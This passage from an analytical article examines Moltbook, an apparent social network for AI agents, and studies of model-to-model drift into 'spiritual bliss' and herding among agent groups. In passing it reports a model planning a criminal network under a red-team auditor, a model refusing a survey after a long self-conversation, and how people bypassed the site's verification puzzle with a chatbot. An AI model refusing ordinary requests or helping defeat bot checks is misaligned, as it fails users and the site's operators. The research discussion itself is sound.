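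Regular timing is better evidence, but only of automation. A person can write an advertisement and schedule it to post every four hours, as Li acknowledges.

In the first version, Li checked whether accounts with irregular timing differed in other ways, as they should if irregular timing reflects human involvement. The differences were slight. The share whose owner's X account had no followers rose from 18.3 percent among the most regular accounts to 28.5 percent among the most irregular, an association of 0.11 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Irregularity also correlated at 0.17 with a score for promotional and otherwise suspicious content, so timing accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in that score. Li wrote that if the timing measure captured only random variation, "we would expect no systematic relationship with content or owner profiles".

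In the second version, which had more data but a cruder content score, both relationships disappeared. Each association was 0.04, well within the range of chance. Li now describes timing, content and ownership as separate dimensions of human influence. They may be separate, but by the standard Li set in the first version, the lack of association counts against the method.

### The shutdown

The second version relies mainly on a different test. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, by Li's count, and returned on 3 February with every agent's credentials reset. Of the accounts that posted in the next six hours, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent of all accounts. Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first, which would confirm that the coefficient detects them.

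This test may be circular. An agent that posted both before and after the shutdown has a gap of at least 44 hours in its record. If it posted every four hours for three days before a 44-hour gap and for two days after it, its coefficient would be about 1.3. It would count as human-influenced even though it never missed a post while the site was up. Li describes removing intervals shorter than one second but doesn't describe removing the shutdown gap. Accounts that returned quickly are especially likely to have this gap, while many accounts in the overall figure don't have it because they stopped before the shutdown or started after it.

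In the second version, Li also calculated timing within separate windows of a few days, which excluded the gap. By this measure, 47.9 percent of accounts active from 3 to 6 February counted as autonomous, up from 9.2 percent before the shutdown. Li attributes this to scheduled agents resuming first because they needed no manual reconfiguration. This explanation contradicts the conclusion from the six-hour test and is hard to reconcile with the reset, which required every owner to act. An early return shows that an owner was paying attention, whether or not that owner wrote the posts.

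Even the dates of the outage are uncertain. The start and end times in Li's methods section are about 68 hours apart. If the outage started one day later, it would have lasted 44 hours, and the start would match the 1 February date Li gives elsewhere. But Li's data include comments from 2 February, when the site should have been offline with either start date.

Li worked fast, finishing in under three weeks with heavy use of AI coding tools, and warns in a note that errors may remain.

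### Where six viral ideas came from

To find out who started the themes that made headlines, Li used a keyword search to find the earliest post on each theme, then checked when the account that posted it was active. Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency promotion and talk of consciousness each began with an irregular account. Anti-human manifestos began with a mixed one, at 0.88. The accounts that first mentioned secret languages and "my human" had posted too little to classify. Both versions describe the viral narratives as "overwhelmingly human-driven".

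Three out of six does not support that description. Li emphasizes that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but only four of the accounts could have shown this, and autonomous accounts were a minority. Four accounts picked at random from those classified in the first version would have a 29 percent chance of including no autonomous one, or 51 percent with the second version's shares.

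The second version's abstract says four of the six themes traced to irregular accounts, but the body still says three. The fourth comes from a new rule that also counts a theme as human if its share of posts fell by more than half after the shutdown. Anti-human content qualified because its share fell from 0.43 to 0.06 percent. But "my human" also fell nearly fourfold, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. A fall in share therefore can't show that people had been writing the posts, and it can also happen because the site fills up with other material.

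It is also unclear how much the first post on a theme matters. Li counted 14,783 posts and comments about consciousness, and most of their authors may never have seen the first one. Li's arguments from style are weaker still, because any current chatbot can write text like both of Li's examples. In the second version of the paper, Li describes the first consciousness post, which discussed error correction in quantum computing and neuroscience, as more consistent with "careful human composition" than with an untrained system. Li also reads the "63 Prophet seats" in Crustafarianism's founding post as human humor.

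The error-correction post apparently came from an agent called Dominus, whose activity Lewis examined separately. On the night of that post, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment. Nobody types that fast, so software was almost certainly writing at least some of the text on an account that Li's method labels human-influenced. The owner could still have suggested the subject.

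### A bot farm

Li's strongest evidence of human control comes from four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, which produced 131,399 comments, or 32.4 percent of all comments in the first version's data. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was twelve seconds. Almost all their activity fell on 5 February, and their share of comments then dropped to 0.5 percent. The obvious explanation is a single operator, although the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which suggests several templates or perhaps several people.

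The bot farm also shows why dividing activity into "human" and "autonomous" is too simple. A person almost certainly started the campaign, but nobody typed the 131,399 comments by hand.

Li also argues that human influence fades quickly as agents reply to one another, halving with every 0.65 levels of reply in the first version. But Li mostly measured length. Posts averaged about 110 words and replies two levels down about 20, whether or not the thread began with an account that Li classed as human-influenced. On any forum, replies tend to be shorter than posts, so shrinking text is little evidence of whose ideas it carries. A related finding reversed within five days. Threads started by autonomous accounts drew more comments than those started by human-influenced ones in the first version (24.8 against 21.8) but fewer in the second (14.7 against 24.3).

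### Studies that assume the opposite

Other researchers have treated the same material as the agents' own writing. In a study of socialization separate from Ning Li's work, Li and colleagues describe Moltbook as an "AI-only society" of autonomous agents. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2026) conclude that more than 150,000 agents formed communities around shared topics without human intervention.

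The text of a post can't show how much of it a person wrote. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) treats every Moltbook user as an agent but notes that information about whether a person directed a given agent is private. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) more cautiously presents its results as patterns on Moltbook, not as clean evidence about independent agents. That caution applies to most measurements of the site, including those of its topics and tone. It matters less for findings about how the platform works, such as the effect of a new checklist on the number of posts.

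Lewis makes the best case for machine authorship, because she looks for accounts that no person could have operated by hand. One of them, eudaemon_0, posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, and 48 percent of the intervals between them were under five seconds. Two of the comments, 704 and 763 characters long, arrived less than a thousandth of a second apart. Such patterns rule out typing by hand. Lewis says they also rule out human puppeteering, but an owner could still have chosen the topics. By Lewis's account, eudaemon_0's main job was to build a security tool for its owner, and it posted mostly about security and trust.

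### What Moltbook has added since

Moltbook reset its credentials after the breach and, from 8 February, limited new agents to three posts and twenty comments in their first day. Later that month it added a puzzle designed to keep people out. Before a post becomes public, the agent must solve a math problem hidden in garbled, lobster-themed text, within a time limit that is easy for a language model to meet but hard for a person.

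According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the puzzle was added to the agents' instructions on 25 February. Over the following week, the share of posts marked as verified fell from 60.3 to 27.6 percent, and most of the rest were left pending. The share flagged as spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 percent. Moltbook loosened its rules on following other agents in the same update, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase, but it didn't prevent it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) also reports that people got around agent verification to run large spam campaigns.

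The puzzle tests only whether a model is available to solve a problem, so a person can pass the problem to a chatbot and then post whatever they like. Real agents can also fail it. Lewis notes that Moltbook briefly suspended eudaemon_0 for failing a challenge. The site's other check, the owner's public post on X, identifies who is responsible for an agent but doesn't show who chose the words in its posts.

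### Grades of human influence

Stewart told Fortune that Moltbook probably held a mixture of human writing, AI writing and things in between. Most of the disagreement is about the things in between, which differ in how much a person decides:

- Ghost-writing: a person writes the post and publishes it under the agent's name.
- Dictation: a person tells the agent what to say, and the model chooses the words.
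- Scripting: a person sets up a template or a campaign, and a program repeats it. By the count in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), token operations, most of them presumably scripted, made up 62.8 percent of 2.19 million posts over sixty days.
- Steering: a person puts beliefs, topics and posting rules into the standing instructions and leaves each post to the agent.
- Prompting without a subject: a person tells the agent to post something. An agent called S1nth wrote that its owner had told it to "go post and shit" and gone back to scrolling.
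- A character file written once: a person describes the agent at the start and never intervenes again.

Timestamps can help identify scripting and can sometimes rule out typing by hand. They can't distinguish between dictation, steering and a character file, because in all three cases the model writes the text and software sends it. Telling these apart would require the owner's private files and chat history.

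Human influence remains even when an owner writes nothing, because OpenClaw supplies a default character file. In July 2026, that file opened with the statement that the agent was not a chatbot and was "becoming someone". An agent with that text in its context may well write about what it is becoming, even if neither its owner nor another agent raised the subject.

A file written once can also affect agents that have never read it. Lewis describes AI-Noon, an assistant to a Muslim household in Singapore, whose setup included prayer reminders and Sufi teachings. On 29 January, AI-Noon explained to other agents the *isnad*, the chain of named narrators that Islamic scholars use to check a saying attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. eudaemon_0 adopted the term for checking who had written and audited the add-ons that agents install. By 8 February, 4,618 posts and comments by other accounts contained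 the word, and only 34 of them mentioned AI-Noon. Nothing in the record suggests that the household asked for this, but without its file the word might never have reached the site.

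## Why do conversations between models drift into strange talk?

A person may have written or prompted any startling post on Moltbook. When a researcher connects two models directly, a person writes only the opening instructions and the models write the rest. These conversations still turn strange, often in the same way across runs.

### The "spiritual bliss" attractor

The best-known example comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on the model's tests that Anthropic published with it in May 2025. Researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them a minimal instruction such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". In 90 to 100 percent of conversations, the instances quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence. Then they thanked each other profusely, and their language became spiritual or poetic. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached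 themes such as cosmic unity. Many contained Sanskrit, strings of emoji, or messages that were blank or held only a stage direction like "[Perfect stillness]".

Anthropic called this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor. "Attractor" is a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. Here it means a theme or style that conversations drift toward from many starting points.

Anthropic reported that 90 to 100 percent of conversations turned to consciousness, but wrote only that "most" went on to spiritual themes. Other writers have misreported the first figure as the share that reached bliss. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post, gives that share as about 100 percent, and Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, give it as more than 90 percent. The difference matters because it isn't very strange for two language models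 with no task to discuss what they are, but it is much harder to explain why they go on to Sanskrit and silence.

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of thirty turns each. The word "consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The most common emoji, a shooting star, appeared in 65.5 percent of conversations, and folded hands appeared in 42.5 percent. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but mostly because one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine-tenths of the total.

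Opus 4 reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of interactions in automated safety tests that gave it a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. In one, an automated auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behavior. Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network with laundered cryptocurrency and dead drops, and ended with lines about a "gateless gate" and a "pathless path". Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed the Anthropic researcher Kyle Fish about these findings, reports that even conversations with a hostile start could end in bliss.

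Something similar happened in Project Vend, an experiment in which Claude agents ran a small shop at Anthropic. One agent, Claudius, managed the shop, and another, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". This is an anecdote, but it shows that agents with tools, customers and a business to run can also drift, at least when nobody is likely to be giving them work.

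When Anthropic let the two instances of Opus 4 end their conversation at any time, the instances ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before the spiritual language, emoji and silence began.

### Other models, other endings

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared several of its models by running 200 thirty-turn conversations per model, with variations on the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. The most common topic was the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 percent), how far the exchange was a performance for Opus 4.6 (46 percent), and uncertainty for Mythos Preview (50 percent).

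Some of this change may come from the labels. The uncertainty Mythos Preview discussed was about its own experience, and it typically opened by asking the other instance what its experience was like. By the Opus 4 card's description, that would probably have counted as talk about consciousness. The choice of measure also affects the figure for Opus 4. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an independent summary of the Mythos Preview results, puts consciousness at about 35 percent for Opus 4, far below 90 percent. This is presumably because many conversations that explored consciousness spent more time on something else.

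The endings changed more clearly. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes the bliss state as long runs of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. It found this in 32 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations but in none by the Claude 4.5 models or their successors. When models talked to copies of themselves, 66 percent of Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57 percent of Opus 4.6's ended in an exchange of single emoji. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55 percent of its conversations ended in circular discussion of why the conversation could not end.

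In one of these, the two instances wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised that if another symbol came, it would leave that as the last word. The other thanked it and made a similar promise, but a turtle emoji and more goodbyes followed. The setup explains much of this, because the program asked each model for thirty replies, whether or not there was anything left to say, and the most natural reply to a goodbye is another goodbye. Two people who had to keep exchanging messages after they had finished talking might do much the same.

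Three later Anthropic system cards have no section on such conversations: the one for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026), the one for Claude Opus 5, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The best recent evidence comes from outside the company. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) paired each of seven models with itself for five conversations of 60 messages. The researchers told the models that they were AI agents with "complete freedom" and opened each conversation with "Hello!". A judge model placed each conversation in one of six phases, and the researchers counted the last two, spiritual convergence and "symbolic compression", as bliss.

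| Model | Developer | Usual result | Example from late in a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Bliss | Stage directions about gratitude and "peaceful silence" |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Google | Bliss | The single word "Presence" in brackets, repeated |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | Bliss | "We met", followed by thoughts on truth and silence |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | Bliss | Short poems beginning "Forever in the quiet" |
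| GPT-4.1 nano | OpenAI | Earlier phases | Offers to help turn a poem into a PDF |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | Earlier phases | Ever later stages of an invented lawsuit about a flood |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Earlier phases | (no example given) |

The four blissful models reached the last two phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there, so bliss is not unique to Claude. The conversations that didn't reach it were also strange. Grok's models followed their lawsuit through hearings, appeals and sanctions, and message after message began with the same invitation to "stay inside the flood docket". This isn't spiritual, but the subject narrowed and the form became repetitive, as in the blissful conversations. Some drift toward repetition appears to be common among models, though what they end up talking about varies.

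The two studies conflict on Sonnet 4.5, since Anthropic found no bliss in any model of that generation. They may have counted different things, because Anthropic's description requires capitals, symbols and celebratory emoji, while the phases used by Lopez-Sola and colleagues include quiet, meditative prose. Sonnet 4.5 may still write serenely but without the emoji. The instructions also differed. Lopez-Sola and colleagues told the models to "engage authentically", which could encourage talk about inner life. Their judge may also have mistaken conversations that were merely winding down for the final phase, since both have short, repetitive messages. To guard against this, they accepted the final phase only if the conversation had already spent some time in the later phases. Applying both sets of criteria to the same transcripts would settle most of the disagreement.

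### How a small lean can grow

In a two-model loop, any tendency in one reply affects the next, and the effect can build up.

Suppose 2 percent of an ordinary reply leans toward spiritual language, too little for most readers to notice. The other model picks up the tone and leans 1.2 times as far. The first model does the same, so the lean after n replies is 2 percent × 1.2ⁿ. It is 2.4 percent after one reply, 12 percent after ten and 77 percent after twenty. If each reply instead multiplies the lean by 0.9, perhaps because the models keep returning to some other subject, it falls to 0.7 percent after ten replies and 0.2 percent after twenty.

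The multiplier matters much more than the starting point. Doubling the initial lean to 4 percent makes the takeover happen only about four replies sooner, whereas lowering the multiplier from just above 1 to just below 1 prevents it. This is why a model can look normal in a single reply and still drift into strange talk in a long conversation. A different partner can also change the result. If one model multiplies the lean by 1.2 and the other by 0.9, each pair of replies multiplies it by 1.08, and the lean takes 94 replies to pass 70 percent. If the second model multiplies it by 0.8 instead, the lean fades.

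This toy model leaves out a great deal. Its most obvious fault is that the lean would pass 100 percent after 22 replies. Multiplying the odds instead of the percentage fixes this, and the lean then takes 26 replies to reach 70 percent. The multiplier of 1.2 is invented, and in a real conversation it would change with the subject. Real models also read the whole conversation, not just the last message, so early messages still have some influence. The toy model also follows only one theme, so it can't explain why philosophy comes before gratitude and gratitude before silence.

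It also doesn't explain the repetition at the end, which probably happens because language models are good at continuing patterns. If the last ten messages are all short and nearly identical, another short, similar message is the most predictable continuation, and each one strengthens the pattern. Repetition can develop without a second speaker. Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Ko and Geiping summarize, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on, until the output settled into alternating between two versions.

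There is good evidence that a finished conversation changes what a model does next. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a 42-question survey about its view of the world. Haiku answered every question when the survey came on its own, but declined every question when the survey followed its 60-message conversation with another instance. In one refusal, it said the conversation had "established something important" about the limits of its self-knowledge. The conclusion the two instances had reached was now part of the context, and Haiku treated it as a reason to refuse.

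The effect is not necessarily harmful, since the models that had room for improvement answered dangerous questions safely more often after the conversations. The gains were larger after blissful conversations, but those conversations came mostly from different models, and a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer. Being in a long, settled conversation may matter more than the spiritual content.

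### Why this lean, and why does it grow?

A feedback loop explains how a tendency could grow, but not where the tendency comes from or why the multiplier is above 1. Four explanations are common.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* that training gave Claude a slight bias toward consciousness and bliss, which grows as models respond to each other. He compares this to an image generator that repeatedly builds on its own pictures. A slight bias toward diversity, almost invisible in one picture, produces caricatures of black people after many rounds. Anthropic says it did not intentionally train Opus 4 for spiritual talk. This is compatible with Alexander's argument, because training a model to be warm, curious and open-minded may well make it a little more like the people who write about cosmic unity.

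The blogger nostalgebraist puts more weight on the character the model is playing. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, the "assistant" that companies train is an underspecified fictional character, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. A user normally gives the assistant something to help with. Without a user, the gaps matter much more, and the training text about AIs alone together includes a lot of talk about awakening.

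A simpler explanation is that the models run out of things to say. No person brings news, asks a question or changes the subject, so the models have only their own earlier messages to work with. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reports that all the models it tested lacked direction. Some pairs began by inventing a small task or question, but the structure faded within a few turns.

Finally, models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy and usually trace to training on human preferences. When a model talks to another model instead of a person, both sides have this tendency, so a flattering remark is likely to receive a slightly more flattering reply. Anthropic describes Opus 4's conversations with itself as "universally enthusiastic".

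These explanations are complementary. A trained disposition or a vague character could supply the initial lean, agreement could push the multiplier above 1, and without outside input nothing would bring it back down. But the predictions differ depending on which explanation is the main cause.

| Main cause | With a different model | With a different opening | With an option to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
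| Trained disposition | A different destination | Little effect in a long conversation | An ending before the lean has grown |
| Underspecified character | Similar drift in similar assistants | No drift if the character is definite | No clear prediction |
| Lack of new input | Drift in every model | Drift starts later if there is more to discuss | An ending when the subject runs out |
| Habit of agreeing | Less drift in critical models | Slower drift after a hostile start | Mutual thanks, then an ending |

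#### Changing the model

Where a conversation drifts clearly depends on the model, which is the factor researchers have tested most thoroughly. Emoji exchanges, invented lawsuits and meditative poems all came from models with equally little to do, so a lack of input can't by itself explain the differences. In data from Lopez-Sola and colleagues, three of the seven models mostly did not reach bliss, and from the twentieth turn on, the identity of the model accounted for 72 percent of the variation along the axis that best separated blissful conversations from the rest. These results count against their conclusion that bliss reflects the dynamics of dialogue and "not the characteristics of a particular model or prompt".

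However, models from four developers reached it, so the cause can't be something that only Anthropic does. Lopez-Sola and colleagues note that the models share training text and similar training methods, and that some may have learned from the outputs of others. The newer models may also have been trained on text about the bliss attractor, which received wide coverage after May 2025. A model that has learned what two AIs are supposed to talk about may write accordingly.

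Ko and Geiping tested whether conversations end up in different places depending on the model, even when the models have a subject to discuss. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side in favor and the other against. They then turned each reply into 384 numbers representing its meaning and compared where the conversations ended. In the plots, conversations between two copies of the same model start close together and move toward different regions for different models. The same happened when the models had neutral roles, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

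Ko and Geiping's numerical test is less convincing than the plots and the repeated runs. For each model, it divides the average squared distance between the model's endpoints and its nearest neighbor's by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They count any score above 1 as separation, and every model meets that threshold. But the formula can't give a score below 1, because the average squared distance already includes the model's own spread. Two groups that overlap completely and are equally spread out would score 2, and four of the eight models listed score less than that.

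Models don't seem to need to agree with each other in order to drift, though agreement may make the drift warmer or faster. Even when the two sides of a debate were told to oppose each other, the conversations moved toward the model's characteristic region. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, both tended to move toward their partner, though not equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew others toward its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano moved easily toward its partners. This fits the idea that the partner affects the multiplier, but the debates were not about bliss, and nobody appears to have measured how a resistant partner affects the drift toward it.

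#### Changing the opening

The most informative test is a small one on DeepSeek V4 Flash. With the standard instruction and "Hello!", all five of its conversations reached bliss. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues kept the instruction but replaced "Hello!" with an arithmetic problem, none of three did. If the trained disposition were strong enough to lead to bliss from any starting point, at least some of those three should have reached it. In terms of the toy model, the arithmetic may have kept the multiplier below 1.

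The same result counts against the idea that models drift into bliss whenever they lack new input. Nobody gave DeepSeek anything new after the first message in either version, yet a single problem at the start was enough to change the direction of the conversation. Models evidently don't need much material to avoid the drift, provided that the opening starts a pattern they can continue.

DeepSeek also failed to reach bliss when the instruction gave it a definite character, once as a tax accountant and once as an accountant who helps clients evade taxes. This fits the idea that the vague assistant character causes the drift. But an accountant also has a subject to discuss, so the drift could also come from having no subject, and there was only one conversation per character. Giving the models a detailed personality but no occupation would better separate the two explanations.

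Results from Claude are less clear-cut. Opus 4 drifted into bliss in 13 percent of its safety tests and in most of its open-ended conversations, which suggests that a task makes bliss less likely but doesn't prevent it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the other side in the safety tests was an auditor with its own agenda. The hostile openings Rodriguez mentions suggest that an unfriendly start doesn't prevent bliss either, but she gives no rate, so we can't tell whether hostility slowed the drift.

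#### Letting the models stop

Anthropic's test with Opus 4 is the only one of these that let the models end the conversation. The models had little left to say, they thanked each other, and their tendency toward strange talk had only seven turns to grow. Each of these facts fits a different explanation, so the test does little to decide between them. But it shows that the late stages depended on the program continuing to prompt the models after the conversation would otherwise have ended. On a forum or in a company's system, where an agent can usually end its turn without posting, long exchanges of emoji should be less common than in the laboratory. They are still possible if each message automatically prompts a reply, as the Project Vend agents show.

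The early endings also bear on whether the models steer toward bliss because they want to be in that state. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 its own transcripts and asked it to interpret them, Opus 4 said that the conversations were joyous, assuming it had experiences at all, and that they should continue. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model inclined to write warmly about spiritual conversations will probably also write warmly about a transcript of one. When the instances could leave, they usually did so before reaching bliss, which is odd if they were aiming for it, although they may not have known what was coming.

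Two more experiments would help separate the explanations. The first would continue a conversation past the point where the models would normally end it, but supply a new question every few turns. If Opus 4 still drifted into spiritual bliss, a lack of input could not be the main cause. The second would remove the spiritual phrases from each message in an ongoing conversation before passing it on. If amplification is responsible, the models' lean toward spiritual talk should stay near its starting level during the editing and begin to grow again when the editing stops.

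## Do agents follow the crowd?

An agent in a group may see what hundreds of others have chosen before it chooses. Herding means picking an option because others have picked it, when one's own judgment alone wouldn't have led to that choice. Moltbook's upvotes can't show how common this is, because nobody knows how the same agents would have voted without seeing the scores. Two laboratory experiments provide such a baseline, one using a choice with no right answer and the other using songs that agents can judge for themselves.

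### Choosing between two letters

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia built groups of up to 1,000 agents, all running the same model. *Science Advances* published the final version in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Half of the agents start with the "opinion" k and half with z. At each step, software picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the others, under random names, with their letters. The agent must then say which opinion it wants to support. The prompt describes the others as "friends" but doesn't mention agreement or offer a reward. The agent has no memory and can't see its own current letter, so the list is nearly all the information it has.

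Models often favor an option because of its name. When the options were "yes" and "no", they strongly favored "yes". The preference between "k" and "z" was much weaker, and the researchers cancelled it by randomly swapping the two letters between updates. Otherwise, copies of one model could agree simply because they favored the same letter. With the swapping, a group can become unanimous only if its agents respond to each other's choices, or by an extraordinary coincidence.

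The researchers describe the state of a group by its lead, m, which is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second. A group split 55 to 45 has a lead of 0.10. They found that the probability of an agent choosing the first option is approximately

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and β is a number they call the majority force. If β is 0, the agent is tossing a coin. If β is very large, the agent almost always joins the majority, however small. With a force of 1.5 and a 55 to 45 split, it joins the majority 57 percent of the time. The formula fits nine of the ten models well. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, leaned slightly against small majorities.

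Physicists use the same formula in the Curie-Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet. Each atom behaves like a tiny compass needle that can point up or down. It tends to line up with the average of the others, while heat flips it at random. When the metal is cool enough, the tendency to line up outweighs the effect of heat and the metal becomes magnetic. The majority force corresponds to the inverse of temperature, so increasing it is equivalent to cooling the magnet.

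De Marzo said in AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* that the models followed this law with surprising precision. The precision is less surprising given how a language model chooses its next word. It turns scores into probabilities, and with two options that conversion always gives this S-shaped curve. The finding therefore means that the difference between the two scores grows roughly in proportion to the lead. The comparison with magnets is still useful because physicists have already worked out how such a system behaves.

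#### How a small lead grows

If every agent updates once, the average result is

new lead = tanh(force × old lead).

With a force of 1.5, a lead of 0.10 grows to 0.15, then 0.22, then 0.32. With a force of 0.8, it shrinks to 0.08, then 0.06, then 0.05, and continues toward zero. Tanh of a small number is almost the number itself, so each round multiplies a small lead by roughly the force, and the lead grows only if the force is above 1. In the experiment the agents update one at a time, which makes the change smoother but doesn't move this threshold.

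A force (β) just above 1 doesn't produce unanimity. At 1.5, the lead stops growing at about 0.86, a split of 93 to 7. Even if all the agents happened to agree, each would have about a 5 percent chance of switching at its next update, so a group of 50 would gain two or three dissenters per round. The chance of switching is about e^(−2β), so the expected number of dissenters in a group of N falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N. De Marzo and colleagues derive this threshold for full agreement, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

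For most models, the majority force weakens as the group grows, while the force needed for full agreement rises. The two eventually cross, and the group size at which they do is the model's critical group size.

| Model | Critical group size | Force needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest group tested | 3.5 at 1,000 agents |

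In one run, the researchers let a group of 150 agents using Llama 3 70B split whenever it failed to agree, then restarted each faction separately. The factions kept splitting until they were small, and a group of 25 quickly agreed. All ten models date from 2023 and 2024, so these limits are weak evidence about the models people use now.

"Beyond human scale" refers to Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain about 150 to 200 relationships. AlphaGalileo's press release concludes that models are "significantly more effective at reaching a shared solution" than people. The experiment doesn't support this, because it didn't give people the same task. Reading a list of letters requires no relationships, and a thousand people who could all see a running tally might well agree too. Öz (2026) makes a similar point in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*,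 quoting De Marzo as saying that "a basic ingredient is in place" but that the agents have not been shown to work together on complex tasks.

#### What sets the limit?

De Marzo and colleagues concluded that the limit comes from the social nature of the prompt rather than from models losing count in a long list. They tested the models' counting by asking which letter was most frequent in a sequence. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which never reached agreement in groups of 50, was right 80 percent of the time on nearly balanced sequences of 501 letters.

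Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, reached the opposite conclusion. When the prompt stated how many agents held each opinion, GPT-4o's majority force no longer weakened as the group grew, and its size limit disappeared. Itkin infers that the limit comes from reading the list. But GPT-4o's answers also stayed accurate for long lists when Itkin asked only which opinion was more common. Together, the results suggest that the model can find the majority when asked to, but doesn't reliably do so when asked what it wants to support.

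Itkin also found no limit for three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's chat model. The force stayed at the top of the measurable range for Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, and near 1.9 for DeepSeek's model. "No limit" has a weaker meaning for DeepSeek's model because Itkin checks only whether the force stays above 1, which is enough for a large majority to form. By the stricter standard of De Marzo and colleagues, a force of 1.9 would sustain full agreement only up to about 45 agents. A larger group would still settle at around 97 percent agreement, which is a consensus for most practical purposes.

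### Forty-eight songs

Agents choosing between k and z have no reason of their own to prefer either letter. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave agents options they could judge. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts offered website visitors 48 unfamiliar songs. Some visitors saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and others did not. Those who saw the counts were split among eight separate "worlds", each with its own counts, so the researchers could see whether the same songs became hits in each world.

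For the new version, Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 songs with the AI music service Suno and used only the titles and lyrics. They gave each agent an age, a gender, a country and two favorite genres. Each agent saw all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and said whether it would recommend each song to others. Each recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent began, and the agents never exchanged messages.

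The researchers ran 17 worlds for each of 13 models:

- One independent world of 1,440 agents, which saw no counts.
- Eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, which saw the counts beside titles in random order.
- Eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents each, which saw the counts and had the titles sorted with the most recommended at the top.

There were 168,480 agents in all. The independent world shows what a model's agents prefer without a crowd, and the eight repeats show how much the results depend on chance.

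#### Measuring a cascade

A cascade is a run of choices in which early choices make later ones more likely to be the same. Hashemi and colleagues measure its results in two main ways, both based on a song's share. A song's share is the fraction of all recommendations in a world that went to that song.

*Divergence* measures how far the shares in an influenced world have moved from those in the independent world. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), summed over all songs, where p is a song's share in the influenced world and q is its share in the independent world. It is zero if the shares match. If there were only two songs and they split recommendations equally in the independent world, a 60 to 40 split in the influenced world would score 0.02 and a 90 to 10 split would score 0.37.

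*Unpredictability* is how much the influenced worlds differ from one another. For each song, the researchers take the difference in its share between every pair of worlds, then average over the 28 pairs and the 48 songs. A cascade that depends on chance should raise both divergence and unpredictability, but if the counts pushed every world toward the same new favorites, divergence could be high while unpredictability stayed low.

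Both measures rose in every model. Unpredictability averaged 0.0239 across the models under strong influence, compared with 0.0028 without counts. These numbers are small because they are averages over 48 songs. To make one influenced world match another, about 57 percent of its recommendations would have to move to different songs, compared with only about 7 percent to make one half of the independent world match the other. Under strong influence, the same model with the same songs therefore produced mostly different hits each time.

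#### Are models worse than people?

Average divergence among the models was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the formula gives great weight to a song that rises from almost nothing. A song that climbs from 0.1 to 10 percent adds 0.46 to the total, while one that climbs from 1 to 10 percent adds 0.23, although the shares moved by similar amounts. Even without counts, the models' tastes were much more concentrated than people's, which left some songs with hardly any independent recommendations.

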